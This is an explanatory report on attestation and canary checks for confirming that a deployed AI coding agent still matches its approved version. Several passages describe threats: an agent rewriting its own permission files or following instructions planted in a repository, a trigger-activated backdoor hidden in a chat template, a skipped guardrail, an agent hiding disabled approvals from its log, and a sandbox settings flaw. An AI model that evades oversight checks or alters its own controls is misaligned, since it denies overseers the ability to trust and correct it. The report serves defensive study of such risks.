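# Boot-time attestation and canary checks for AI systems

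## What can change in an AI system, and what a check can show

Boot-time attestation and canary checks are two ways to find out whether an AI system is still the one that somebody approved. Attestation gives another party evidence it can check about the state of a system's files and programs. Boot-time attestation takes that evidence from a record of the software the machine loaded as it started. A canary check examines the system's behaviour by repeating an earlier test to see whether the result still matches the one recorded. Attestation comes from ordinary computer security, where network operators and cloud companies use it to isolate compromised machines. Most designs that extend it to AI agents date from 2025 and 2026.

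### A coding agent on a company server

In this report's running example, a company runs a coding agent on its own server. The agent program sends a task to a language model, carries out the actions the model outputs (such as opening a file or running tests), and sends back the results until the model finishes. The company downloaded the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, from a public release and stores them as files on its own disk. Four smaller files shape what the agent does: a system prompt with standing instructions, a list of tools, permission settings, and a memory file in which the agent keeps notes for later tasks. The permission settings let the agent edit one code repository and require a person's consent for anything else. The company's security team tested and approved the system in March, and in June someone asks whether the same system is still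 running.

| Layer | What it is on this server | What an unapproved change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Code on the mainboard that runs first | Control everything that starts later |
| Bootloader | The program that loads the operating system | Load a doctored kernel |
| Kernel and drivers | The core of the operating system, with the driver for the graphics processor | Hide files and processes from security tools |
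| Inference and agent programs | The software that runs the model and carries out its requests | Skip the request for consent, or copy code to an outsider |
| Model weights | Files of numbers | Replace the model with a cheaper or retrained one |
| System prompt | Standing instructions | Drop the instruction to run tests |
| Tool list | The programs the agent may call | Point a familiar tool name at different code |
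| Permission settings | What the agent may do without asking | Remove the need for consent |
| Memory file | Notes from earlier tasks | Carry a bad instruction into every later task |

Each layer depends on the ones that started before it. For example, a compromised kernel can give the agent program a different system prompt from the one on the disk, and no check in the agent program will reveal the change.

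Published designs check different layers of this stack, and a pass covers only the layers checked. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a simulated system for agents that work across organisations, compares the model, the tools and the system prompt with approved versions before the agent runs. It does not check the program files, containers or host machine. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) starts lower, with the graphics processor and the monitor that isolates the agents, and also checks the agent code, the models and the small add-on weight files that adapt them. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a design for reviewing grant applications, combines the inference program, weights, prompt template and security settings into one chained value.

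### Four sources of change

Mistakes and updates probably account for most changes. An administrator might loosen permission settings to debug a problem and forget to restore them, or a routine update might replace the inference program. Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation*, which describes how the company screens machines in Azure, mentions hosts that arrive from the factory with a security misconfiguration alongside hosts that someone tampered with in the datacenter. At scale, an honest mistake can do as much damage as an attack. A single bad software push can make a whole fleet of machines unsafe at once, according to *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind several of the field's standards.

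Outside attackers, by contrast, try to hide what they changed. Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* that malware with administrator rights can conceal itself from security tools. A bootkit runs before the operating system does, where antivirus software cannot see it. On the example server, an attacker might leave the weights alone and add one line to the system prompt.

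The system's operator or the company hosting the machine can also make the change. In the example, the operator is the company itself, which has little reason to fool itself but may have reason to mislead its customers. If the company moves the agent to a rented server, the hosting company controls the hardware. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) considers an operator that is required by regulation to run a particular audited model. If someone swaps the model or disables a safety filter on the host, the agent's activity log can be complete and correctly signed but still wrong, because the log comes from the machine under suspicion. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar concern, that a developer may advertise a guardrail (a filter on what the agent does and answers) and then skip it through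 negligence or malice.

The last source of change is the agent itself. The coding agent is designed to write to its memory file and read it back at the next task. If the operating system also lets it write to the folder with the permission settings, it can edit those too, perhaps because a task seemed to require it or because it followed an instruction in the repository. (The files that an agent both reads and can rewrite make up its self-state, which is covered in a separate section.) Jin and colleagues see the same danger in their own design, where an agent that can run arbitrary commands inside the protected environment could bypass the guardrail.

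These sources differ in what they can do to the checker, which affects how a check should be designed. A nightly script that compares files with saved copies will catch the forgotten permission change. It will not reliably catch changes made by an attacker with administrator rights, who can edit the script, or by the operator, who wrote it. Whether it catches changes made by the agent depends on which files the agent's account can write to.

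### Hashes and signatures

Comparing a hundred gigabytes of weights with a saved copy is slow, and the saved copy needs protection too. A cryptographic hash function removes most of this difficulty by turning a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, whether the file is a one-page prompt or the full set of weights. A measurement is a hash of a component, taken before the machine uses the component. A reference value is the measurement that the approved component should have, recorded in advance.

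NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), a US federal standard, specifies SHA-256. NIST calls such functions secure because nobody can feasibly find a file that matches a given hash, or two different files with the same hash. Any change to a file will almost certainly change its hash. An attacker who wants to replace the approved system prompt unnoticed would need a different text with the same hash, which NIST considers infeasible to find.

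Cryptographers test that assumption by attacking versions of the hash function with some of its steps removed. SHA-256 has 64 steps. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps*, found a way to produce two inputs with the same hash for a 38-step version, but it would take about 2^104 operations, which is far beyond any computer. A 36-step version needs about 2^58, which is within practical reach. Their method failed at 39 steps of SHA-256. That leaves a wide margin, so an attacker will do better to alter the reference value, the program that does the comparison, or the file after the comparison.

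A matching hash means the file is the same, bit for bit. A mismatch shows that the file changed but not how much, so it can't distinguish a corrected spelling in the system prompt from a new instruction to skip code review.

Digital signatures protect the reference values. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. A program hashes the data and combines the hash with the private key to make the signature. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the signature matches the data, and nobody can feasibly forge a matching signature without the private key. If the security team signs its list of reference values in March, an attacker who edits the list in May cannot sign the edited version without the team's private key.

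A signature shows that someone with the key signed these exact data, so it is reliable only if the key stays secret. The NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) describes the PKFail case, in which vendors shipped computers that still trusted a manufacturer's test certificates. Some test keys had leaked, so attackers could get past the start-up protection. Signatures can also fail if someone finds a weakness in the mathematics behind them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's researchers used an AI model to weaken HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The attack does not affect any production system.

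### Where trust starts, and who judges

A script on the example server that hashes every layer in the table can print "no change" even when files have changed, because it runs on top of the kernel and a modified kernel can give it the old files. So something should measure the kernel before it starts. The bootloader can do this, but then something has to measure the bootloader. This chain ends at the root of trust, a component that nothing beneath it checks, so everyone has to assume it works correctly.

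*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), which provides the field's common vocabulary, illustrates the chain with a device whose first code sits in read-only memory. That code measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the kernel, and the kernel can measure an application. Each component is measured before it starts and must be unable to alter that measurement afterwards. The manufacturer vouches for the read-only code, which nothing measures. On the example server, the root of trust consists of the first firmware code and a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that stores measurements and signs reports of them.

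Thomas and colleagues observe that hardware matters because, without it, a compromised operating system would send a remote party the same reassuring report as a sound one. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* uses no such hardware and runs its comparisons unsigned, in the same process as the agent system, on the grounds that no separate, untrusted party produces the measurement. This is reasonable for a simulation, but on a real server the operating system is such a party.

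This arrangement has three roles with standard names. The attester is the system under examination, here the coding server. The verifier checks the attester's evidence against the reference values, and in the example the security team runs it on a separate small machine. The relying party acts on the result. Here it is the company's code repository, which gives the agent access only after a favourable result. One machine may play several roles, but if the coding server were its own verifier, anyone who controlled the server could also decide the result.

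Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of the attester, from trust, a choice that another party makes about the attester. The choice has to have consequences. The Trusted Computing Group notes that a verifier does nothing for security if its results go into a log that nobody reads. Azure responds to a failed attestation by cutting off communication to and from the host and opening an investigation. The host can rejoin only once the analysis is complete.

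### Secure boot and measured boot

Secure boot and measured boot both protect a machine's startup. Secure boot blocks unapproved code, while measured boot lets any code run and records it, so the machine may end up in any state but the record will show which one. According to the firmware guide *Introduction to the Secure Boot Chain*, both act just before a component runs. Secure boot verifies the component at that point, while measured boot only stores its hash so that someone can judge the chain later. *Secure Boot and Authenticated Boot Processes*, a chapter of the early textbook *Trusted Computing Platforms*, calls measured boot "authenticated boot".

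On an ordinary PC or server, secure boot uses two lists of certificates and hashes, one for denied software and one for allowed software. The firmware runs a program only if it matches the allow list and doesn't match the deny list. The firmware checks the bootloader, which then usually checks the kernel. Meanwhile, measured boot adds each program's hash to registers in the TPM called PCRs. A verifier can later ask the TPM for a signed report of the PCR values.

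A careful operator wants both secure boot and measured boot, as one kind of attack shows. An intruder could replace the server's bootloader with an older version that the vendor signed and that has a known flaw. Secure boot lets that version through unless it is on the deny list. The BlackLotus bootkit exploited a Windows bootloader flaw, and affected machines still indicated that Secure Boot was active and enforcing. According to the NSA, blocking the vulnerable bootloaders took time because on many devices their hashes did not fit into the memory reserved for the deny list. Thomas and colleagues note that attestation reveals attacks but does not stop them. Measured boot would therefore also let the machine start, but it would record the old bootloader's hash, which differs from the reference value for the current one.

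Secure Boot and TPM attestation can each be enabled without the other. The NSA warns administrators not to assume that Secure Boot is on just because TPM attestation is in use. The TPM records the Secure Boot settings, but a verifier has to check them.

By default, both mechanisms also cover only the firmware, the bootloader and usually the kernel. Someone has to set up further measurements to cover the lower two thirds of the table, from the agent program to the memory file. And a record made at start-up can't show a later attack on the running system, which is a serious gap on a server that seldom restarts.

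### Unchanged, free of flaws, well behaved

If the coding server passes attestation in June, the company has good evidence that the measured parts are the ones the security team approved in March. Passing does not show that the system has no flaws or that it behaves well, though people easily read it that way. Even the RATS specification refers to systems in a good state "for some value of 'good'".

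If the inference program had an unknown bug in March that let a specially built request run commands on the server, every measurement in June would still match, because the bug is part of the file that the team hashed. This happened on a large scale with BootHole, a flaw in GRUB, a bootloader common on Linux machines. The flaw let a malformed configuration file run arbitrary code at start-up, and machines accepted several generations of flawed GRUB as trusted software until deny lists blocked them.

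Even if the software has no bugs and the weights, prompt and permissions are all as approved, the agent may still write a login page that stores passwords in plain text, because the model learned to do so in training. It may also follow an instruction that someone planted in a repository file.

Jin and colleagues tested both whether a check could prove that an AI agent's guardrail had run and how well the guardrail worked. They ran it inside a protected environment that signs evidence of which guardrail code ran, then tampered with the system. The verification caught a modified line of guardrail code in 10 out of 10 trials, a changed byte in the signed evidence in 100 out of 100, and an altered answer in 100 out of 100. But Llama Guard 3, a content filter they used as one of the guardrails, caught only 54% of the unsafe material in their test, and 41% of what it flagged as unsafe was harmless.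 A user could therefore have near-certain proof that the filter ran on an answer, even though it misses almost half of unsafe material. The guardrail's code is also public, so a malicious developer can practise against it until something gets through. These results support their conclusion that nobody should advertise such a proof as a proof of safety.

A check can also fail after a change that makes the server safer, such as when an administrator installs the fix for the buggy inference program. The check fails because the program has changed. A mismatch is a reason to investigate, but it isn't evidence of harm until someone has done so.

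The value of knowing that a system is unchanged depends on how well it was evaluated. The Trusted Computing Group argues that a hash becomes meaningful only once it is tied to something like an audit. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) similarly argues that attesting an agent's tools gives assurance about their quality and safety only to the extent that the evaluation before approval was rigorous. If a team spent two weeks in March trying to make an agent misbehave, a matching hash in June means the results still apply to the software on the server. The match would give much less assurance if the team had approved the agent after only a brief look.

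Canary checks test behaviour more directly than attestation does, because they make the system do something. The team might have the agent write a small login page every morning and compare it with the one from March. This can reveal a change in a layer that nobody thought to measure. But like attestation, a canary check only looks for change. If the agent stored passwords in plain text in March and the team recorded that page as the expected result, a page with the same flaw will pass in June.

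## Deciding what must stay the same and recording it

Every check in June compares the server with the record the security team made in March, so it can only detect changes to things the team recorded. The team has to decide which parts must stay the same, then measure each one in a way that gives the same value as long as nothing important changes.

### Three classes of parts

The agent adds notes to its memory file as it works, so a check that required the whole server to stay the same would fail within hours. The team therefore sorts the server's parts into three classes. Fixed parts must stay exactly as they were, and if one changes, the team treats the result as a new system and repeats the March evaluation. Parts in the second class may change with approval, after a named person reviews the new version and adds its hash to the record. Parts in the third class may change freely, so they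 have no reference value.

| Part | Class | What goes into the record |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, tokenizer and chat template | Fixed | A hash of each file, built as a tree for the largest |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature | Fixed | A hash of the settings in a standard layout |
| Firmware, bootloader, kernel and drivers | With approval | Start-up measurements for each accepted version |
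| Inference and agent programs | With approval | A hash of each program file and library |
| System prompt | With approval | A hash of its exact bytes |
| Tool list | With approval | A hash of each tool's code and description |
| Permission settings | With approval | A hash of the settings in a standard layout |
| Memory file | Free | Its location and who may write to it |

The tokenizer cuts text into the pieces that the model reads, and the chat template joins the system prompt and the user's messages into one text. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is. People easily forget all three because they come bundled with the model or are set in a start-up command.

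*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) similarly distinguishes what an agent can do from what it chooses to do. The model, tools and permissions determine what it can do. They seldom change, and in Zhou's design any change cancels the agent's credentials until a person or organisation reauthorises the agent. Conversations and memory, which influence what the agent chooses to do, change all the time and don't affect the hash.

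In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) want developers to publish such a division for every agent. They call all the software around the model the harness, and propose listing which of its parts may change, which may not, who can authorise a change and what enforces the rule. They cite a test on 50 mobile app tasks in which the same model scored 2% with one harness and 12% with another. A record of the weights alone would be identical for both systems.

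Each approval should be recorded. Gertler and colleagues would store the old and new values, who requested the change, who authorised it, how long it was in force and whether anyone reversed it. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) has a stricter rule for skills, the packaged capabilities that an agent loads. A skill stays frozen for the whole session, and if the agent tries to edit one, a person has to decide whether to allow it. The log keeps the hashes from before and after the edit and the person's decision, even if they refuse, and an edited skill has to pass verification again before the next session. Without such rules, someone can swap the model, add a tool or weaken the prompt after approval without a new review, which Quadri (2026) calls "definition drift" in *KYA*, a governance tool for agents.

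The memory file has no reference value, but it still needs some control. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, models each stored item as a value plus seven other fields, including where it came from and on whose authority. Most memory systems store only the value explicitly. In the survey's model of a governed system, new items stay in quarantine until their source has been checked. A later section covers the harder problem of telling an agent's proper notes from harmful ones.

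### What a wrong class costs

Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, measured what happens when a record leaves something out. They built a small AI system with a manifest, a list of hashes covering six components that included the model, the system prompt and the tools. They then changed things the manifest did not cover, and the manifest check passed every time. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 altered 33% of the outputs on 120 tasks, and adding an instruction to the chat template altered 78%.

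They also put an instruction into the chat template that took effect only when a trigger appeared in the user's input. On ordinary tasks the system made the same decisions as the clean one, so tests of its outputs passed as well. On 58 tasks with the trigger, 86% of its outputs were harmful. This can happen to the company if it treats a part that must stay the same as one that may change, which is why the table lists the chat template in the same row as the weights.

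The opposite mistake causes false alarms. When Su and colleagues reworded the system prompt without changing its meaning, every decision stayed the same but the check failed. An occasional alarm like that takes someone a few minutes to deal with. But if the company put the memory file in the fixed class, the alarm would go off every day and the staff would soon ignore it. If the kernel were in the fixed class, every security patch would require a full evaluation, so administrators would put patches off.

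The weights should be fixed, not changeable with approval. Otherwise, a manager could accept a retrained model after a quick look, and the March test results would no longer apply to it. When the team is unsure about a part, requiring approval is a sensible default, since somebody will at least see each change.

A company's existing inventory may leave out things that must stay the same. Many firms keep a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program, and there are versions for AI. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026), which proposes its own format, scored three existing kinds on what they cover. All three got zero for prompt hashes, tool descriptions and tool permissions. Those are the parts of the example server that an attacker could change with a single line of text.

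### Measuring weights, settings, prompts and tools

An ordinary hash of a 100-gigabyte weight file works, but to check any part of the file a program must read all of it. A hash tree avoids this. The Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page describes one that Linux can build for any read-only file:

1. Divide the file into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and hash each block. With SHA-256 each hash takes up 32 bytes.
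2. Pack the hashes into new blocks of 4,096 bytes, which hold 128 hashes each, and hash those blocks.
3. Repeat until only one block remains. Its hash is the root hash.

A 100-gigabyte file has about 24.4 million blocks. Their hashes fill about 191,000 blocks, the hashes of those blocks fill about 1,500, and the next two levels have 12 blocks and 1 block. Changing any byte of the file changes every hash above it, up to the root. To check one block of weights, the kernel needs only that block and the four blocks of hashes above it. The whole tree adds less than 1% to the file's storage space.

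Linux can then report the file's hash immediately, whatever the file's size, and it checks each block when a program reads it from the disk. An altered block therefore causes an error only when something tries to read it. A small file containing only the top block of hashes would have the same root hash as the large file, so fs-verity hashes the root again together with the file's size. The result differs from the file's plain SHA-256 hash. The team should record the method next to each value, or a later check may report a mismatch for a file that nobody changed.

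Two settings files can mean the same thing but have different hashes, because a program may reorder its settings or add a space when it saves them. *RFC 8785*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines a canonical form for JSON, a text format that many programs use for settings. It sorts the names, removes the spaces between items and writes every number in one fixed way. For example, `{"top_p": 1.0, "temperature": 0.70}` becomes `{"temperature":0.7,"top_p":1}`, which has the same hash however the program arranged the original.

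The canonical form keeps the order of items in a list, which is right for permission rules because some programs apply the first rule that matches. It also forbids two settings with the same name, because two programs could read them differently. Very long numbers need care because the format rounds them to about 16 digits, so two different account numbers could get the same hash. Rundgren and colleagues recommend storing such numbers as text.

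The team should hash the settings that the agent actually uses, which may differ from those in the configuration file. If the file doesn't set the temperature, the program uses its default, and an update can change that default without changing the file. Gertler and colleagues recommend recording the full configuration in effect at the start of each run for similar reasons.

For prompts, the team hashes the exact bytes, so a person has to review every edit, however small. If the agent inserts something that varies, such as the date, the team can hash the rest of the text and record separately which values are allowed. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for financial institutions, recommends a registry that holds a hash for each version of a prompt. Every time someone calls the agent, the system compares the prompt's hash with the one in the registry. If they differ, it suspends the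 agent until a reviewer has looked at the change.

A tool's name is weak evidence of what the tool does. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* compares each tool's module and function name with the approved ones. This detects a familiar tool name that now points to a different function, but it would miss new code under the same module and function names. Zhou hashes the source code of open-source tools along with the name, version and permissions. For closed-source tools, Zhou can only hash the public description, so the vendor could change the code without changing the hash. If the coding agent calls a tool on someone else's server, a matching record shows only that the tool's description is the same as in March.

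### One signature over the whole list

The team now has hashes for dozens of files. These are usually recorded in a manifest, which lists every file with its hash and carries a single signature. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that if each file is signed separately, people can mix signed files from different versions. Someone could pair this year's weights with last year's configuration file, and both signatures would be valid.

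CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends signing a list of hashes of the model's files. The signer hashes each file, or portions of very large files, puts the list of hashes into canonical form and signs it. To verify a model, a program first checks the signature, then hashes the files on the disk again and compares each result with the list. The model passes only if every hash matches. Because the hashes are separate, a computer can calculate many at once.

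*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common file format for such signatures. The signature sits in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has used this format since March 2025 to sign every model it publishes in its own catalogue. IBM's *Signature verification* page explains how to check its Granite models.

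The company in the example needs two manifests. The publisher's manifest shows that the downloaded weights are the ones the publisher released. The team's own manifest adds local files, such as the system prompt and permission settings. CoSAI advises checking a model immediately after download and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory, because someone could alter the files in between.

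The publisher's signature stops matching if the company modifies the weights. Companies often quantize a model, which means storing its numbers less precisely to save memory, and the smaller files have different hashes. CoSAI expects whoever makes such a copy to sign it, and a draft standard by Sharif defines a separate signed record for quantized versions. Without such a record, the company can show that its copy hasn't changed since March but can't show that it came from the publisher's release.

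### Files that should not be there

A list of hashes normally covers the files that existed when somebody made it. Verification fails if one of those files is missing, as Red Hat demonstrated by deleting the configuration file of a signed Granite model. But a file added later has no entry on the list, so a program that checks only the listed files won't detect it.

Many programs check for optional settings files and apply them if they exist. *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), an entry in the OSV database of software flaws, describes a related problem in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code was supposed to protect its settings from code running inside its sandbox, but it left one settings file unprotected if the file was missing at start-up. A later version fixed the flaw.

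The record therefore needs an entry for every optional file that the agent program would read, giving either the file's hash or the fact that it must not exist. An empty file doesn't count as absent, because it has its own hash and some programs treat it differently from a missing one. For whole folders, such as the one with the model, the check should compare the complete list of file names with the recorded list and fail if it finds an extra one.

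Exceptions weaken this rule. IBM's command for checking Granite skips the folder and file that the download tool Git creates. That is reasonable for a fresh download, but the check will also miss any new file added in a place it skips. The team should therefore keep the list of exceptions short and sign it with the rest.

### Approved values for the start-up software

Files on the disk have one hash each, but start-up measurements are harder to list. The TPM combines them in its PCRs, so each PCR value depends on everything added to it and on the order. Ryan Hurst works out the consequence in Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server*. He imagines a fleet of machines with 3 firmware versions, 2 bootloaders, 4 kernels and 3 initial disk images (the temporary files a kernel uses while starting). For one hardware model, that gives

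3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 72

valid combinations of PCR values. With five hardware models there are 5 × 72 = 360. If the company then approves a fifth kernel, it has to add 18 combinations for each hardware model, or 90 in all. Start-up options multiply the number again, and some machines measure the same components in a different order from one start to the next.

The 72 combinations come from only 3 + 2 + 4 + 3 = 12 components, and a fifth kernel adds just one more. A verifier can check individual components rather than whole combinations if the server also sends its event log, the ordered list of measurements behind the PCR values. Hurst compares four policies for deciding what to accept and ranks them from strongest to weakest assurance. The stronger policies cost more to run.

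| Policy | What the verifier accepts | Assurance | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Only PCR values on a fixed list | Strongest, if the list is correct | Highest, because any update breaks the match |
| Event-log policy | A log that fits the PCR values and whose entries all meet the rules | Strong where the verifier can interpret the entries | High, because each vendor's log format needs special knowledge |
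| Signed baseline | Any PCR values that the security team signed | Depends on the signing key and on what the team signs | Lower, with a new signature for each update |
| Node identity only | A known machine, whatever software it runs | None about the software | Lowest |

Hurst considers exact matching practical only where one software image always produces one measurement, as in the small sealed environments called enclaves. Large operators have mostly moved to event logs. The descriptions in these logs are not part of the hash, so an attacker can relabel an entry without changing the PCR value. The rules should rely on the hashes and treat the descriptions as hints.

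Signed baselines are convenient because the verifier needs only the team's public key, and the team can sign new values before an update. However, an old signature stays valid unless something cancels it. An attacker could reinstall last year's flawed kernel and present the baseline the team signed for it, as with the old bootloader that Secure Boot accepts. An expiry date on each baseline limits how long this works. Checking only the node's identity would not have caught any of the changes in this report's example, since the server is the same machine throughout.

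Hurst expects most organisations to combine policies. On the coding server, the team might use an event-log policy for the firmware and kernel, which get regular updates, and exact hashes for the weights and prompt files, which are the same at every start.

### Why vendors seldom publish the values

The team would have much less to do if the makers of the firmware and the kernel published the expected measurements with each release. The Trusted Computing Group specifies a format for publishing them for PC firmware, and an internet standard requires suppliers of software for network devices with TPMs to publish signed values. Hurst reports that most manufacturers don't publish expected measurements, because nobody forces them to. Some measurements also involve methods that the vendor keeps secret. Intel, for example, discloses part of its start-up protection only under a confidentiality agreement.

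Even a willing vendor can publish only some of the values. NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* page says the company provides them for each release of its systems, but only for PCRs that stay the same across machines and configurations. On Amazon's cloud servers, the two PCRs that normally cover the first start-up code hold constant values so that Amazon can update that code safely, according to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*. Customers don't have to revise their records for those updates, but they also can't use those PCRs to detect a change in that code.

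Most companies end up creating reference values by installing the approved software on a clean computer of their own, starting it and saving the measurements. This takes little work, but it works only if the computer really is clean. If its firmware already contained malicious code, the team would record that code as approved, and every server infected with the same code would pass.

### Who may alter the record

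Anyone who can change the record can approve anything, so the coding server should not hold the private key that signs the record or the only copy of it. The agent's account should not be able to write to the record. Gertler and colleagues want the log of changes kept outside the area that the agent can edit, but they warn that safe storage is not enough, because an agent that could switch off an approval could also leave that event out of the log. Something independent of the agent has to compare the log with the settings in force.

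The person who requests a change should not be the one who signs it, which protects against carelessness as much as malice. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a further safeguard for models, in which the signer gets a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model, and a log that others can inspect records each signature. This prevents a dishonest employee from secretly signing a model in the company's name.

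None of this constrains the company. Quadri's system explicitly assumes that the operator who holds its secret key is trustworthy. The record on the example server depends on the same assumption, since the company's team makes and signs it. A customer who doubts the company needs a copy of the March manifest that the company can't replace, such as one that an outside auditor signed and kept.

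## Proving to another machine what was started

The verifier in the example runs on a separate small machine and can't look inside the coding server. It has to judge the server by what the server sends, and an attacker who controls the operating system can make the server send anything. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay), a guide to attestation for routers and similar equipment, calls this the "Lying Endpoint" problem. A TPM helps because it holds a short summary of the start-up, which the server's software can add to but can't rewrite. The software keeps the detailed log, the TPM signs the summary, and the verifier uses the summary to check the log.

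### Each stage measures the next

In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one, sends the hash to the TPM and writes an entry in the event log before handing over control. A doctored bootloader's hash is therefore already in the TPM when the bootloader runs its first instruction.

The Linux system that Thomas and colleagues built shows how the stages divide the work:

| Stage that measures | What it hashes | PCR |
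|---|---|---|
| Firmware | The shim, a small signed program that starts the bootloader | 4 |
| Firmware | The Secure Boot settings | 7 |
| Shim | GRUB, the bootloader | 4 |
| GRUB | The options it passes to the next stage | 8 |
| GRUB | The initial disk image and the kernel | 9 |
| Start-up script | systemd, the program that starts all other services | 11 |
| Start-up script | Two security policies that the kernel will enforce later | 11 |

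A TPM has at most 24 PCRs, and each has room for one hash. By convention, as Fedorkow and colleagues explain, most even-numbered registers cover code and the odd-numbered ones beside them cover that code's settings. With separate registers, the company can update its kernel without changing the values for the firmware. But a single register may have to cover thousands of measurements, so the TPM combines them with an operation called extend:

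`PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)`

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || means the TPM joins the two values end to end before it hashes them. The register starts at zero after a restart. Software can't set a start-up register to a value of its choice and can only extend the value already there.

### The same calculation with small numbers

A toy hash function, h(x, y) = (7x + 3y) mod 101, illustrates the effect. Here "mod 101" means the remainder after division by 101. The register starts at 0, and the measurements are 12 for the firmware, 30 for the bootloader and 5 for the kernel.

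1. h(0, 12) = 0 + 36 = 36
2. h(36, 30) = 252 + 90 = 342, which leaves a remainder of 39
3. h(39, 5) = 273 + 15 = 288, which leaves a remainder of 86

The register ends at 86. A different bootloader, or the same measurements in a different order, leads to a different result:

| Measurements in order | After the first | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 30, 5 (approved) | 36 | 39 | 86 |
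| 12, 31, 5 (changed bootloader) | 36 | 42 | 6 |
| 30, 12, 5 (first two swapped) | 90 | 60 | 31 |

The verifier checks the event log by repeating this calculation, which is known as replaying the log. Suppose an attacker installs the bootloader that measures 31 and, once the server is running, changes its log entry to 30. The verifier replays 12, 30 and 5 and gets 86, but the TPM has signed 6, so the log must be false. The log doesn't need its own signature, because any edit makes the replayed result differ from the registers.

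The toy function is not secure. If the register holds 6, malicious software can extend it with 82, and since 7 × 6 + 3 × 82 = 288, the register returns to 86. Anyone can find 82 with school algebra. With SHA-256, nobody knows a feasible way to find a measurement that leads back to an approved value.

The attacker could instead try to reset the registers to zero and feed in the approved measurements. The design prevents this only if nothing can reset the registers without also restarting the first firmware code. Some hardware has failed to meet that condition. *TPMSpy* (Lacko and Švenda, 2026), a study of how operating systems use TPMs, cites several attacks in which researchers reset certain TPM chips while the computer kept running and then measured parts of the system again.

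### From a random number to a verdict

The verifier can ask for evidence at any time after the server has started. The exchange has five steps:

1. The verifier generates a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the server with a list of the PCRs it wants.
2. A reporting program on the server passes the request to the TPM.
3. The TPM reads those PCRs, adds the nonce and signs the result with a private key that never leaves the chip. This signed statement is the quote.
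4. The server sends back the quote and the event log.
5. The verifier checks both and decides.

The reporting program doesn't have to be trustworthy. If it alters the quote, the signature no longer matches, and if it alters the log, the replay fails. The worst it can do is not answer, which the company should treat as a failed check.

Fedorkow and colleagues list six reasons for a verifier to reject a device:

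| Check | What a failure may mean |
|---|---|
| The signature is correct | Someone altered the quote or forged it |
| The nonce is the one the verifier sent | Someone sent an old quote |
| The replayed log gives the signed PCR values | Someone edited the log |
| The important entries match reference values | A component changed |
| The whole log meets the policy | Something unexpected happened, such as a start from a removable drive |
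| The answer came soon enough | The evidence is out of date |

If the PCR values already match approved ones exactly, the verifier can skip the log.

The verifier has to check the quote's signature first. *Go Event Log* (2024), a software library for verifiers, divides the work into verifying the quote, replaying the log, and reading details from the entries. The library does only the last two, so the program that uses it must verify the quote beforehand. If the program skips that step, an attacker can supply a false log and made-up PCR values that match it, and the replay will succeed.

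Google's go-attestation library once contained a subtler form of this mistake, according to the Go vulnerability database. The library accepted a quote that covered only some PCRs, or none, and a verifier could then treat a full set of PCR values as if the TPM had signed them all. An attacker on the server could make up log entries for the registers the quote left out. Version 0.4.0 fixed the flaw. In June 2026, Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-51648 · Google · Go-Attestation* (2026) described another flaw in the same library. An attacker could craft an event log that added hashes of their choice to the verifier's list of trusted ones. The verifier reads data from machines that may be hostile, so the company has to keep the verifier's software up to date as carefully as the coding server's.

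### What the random number shows about time

Without a nonce, an attacker could save a quote from the clean server in March and send it again in June. The signature would be genuine and the log would match. A fresh nonce for each request prevents this, because the old quote contains the nonce from March. The verifier must also choose unpredictable nonces. If it counted upwards, the attacker could collect quotes for the next thousand nonces while the server was still clean.

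Birkholz and colleagues note that a nonce lets a verifier tell that the attester signed the evidence after the verifier chose the nonce, but not how long before signing the attester took the measurements. If the coding server last restarted in March, a quote from June has a fresh signature over measurements from March. Intel warns that a newly installed kernel does not appear in the measurements until the machine restarts. If an administrator installs a security patch in May and forgets to restart the server, the June quote will still show the old kernel. The quote is correct, because the old kernel is still running, and the team can see from it that the patch has not taken effect.

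With nonces, every check needs a message in each direction, and the verifier has to remember which number it sent to which machine. Birkholz and colleagues describe two alternatives. The attester can sign a timestamp, which requires a clock that the verifier trusts. Or a separate service can send a new shared identifier to all machines at regular intervals, and each machine includes the latest one in its evidence. The verifier then stores only a few recent identifiers, however many machines it checks, but it will accept any evidence from the current interval. With a single server, the company has little reason to use anything but nonces.

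### Tying the signature to a particular server

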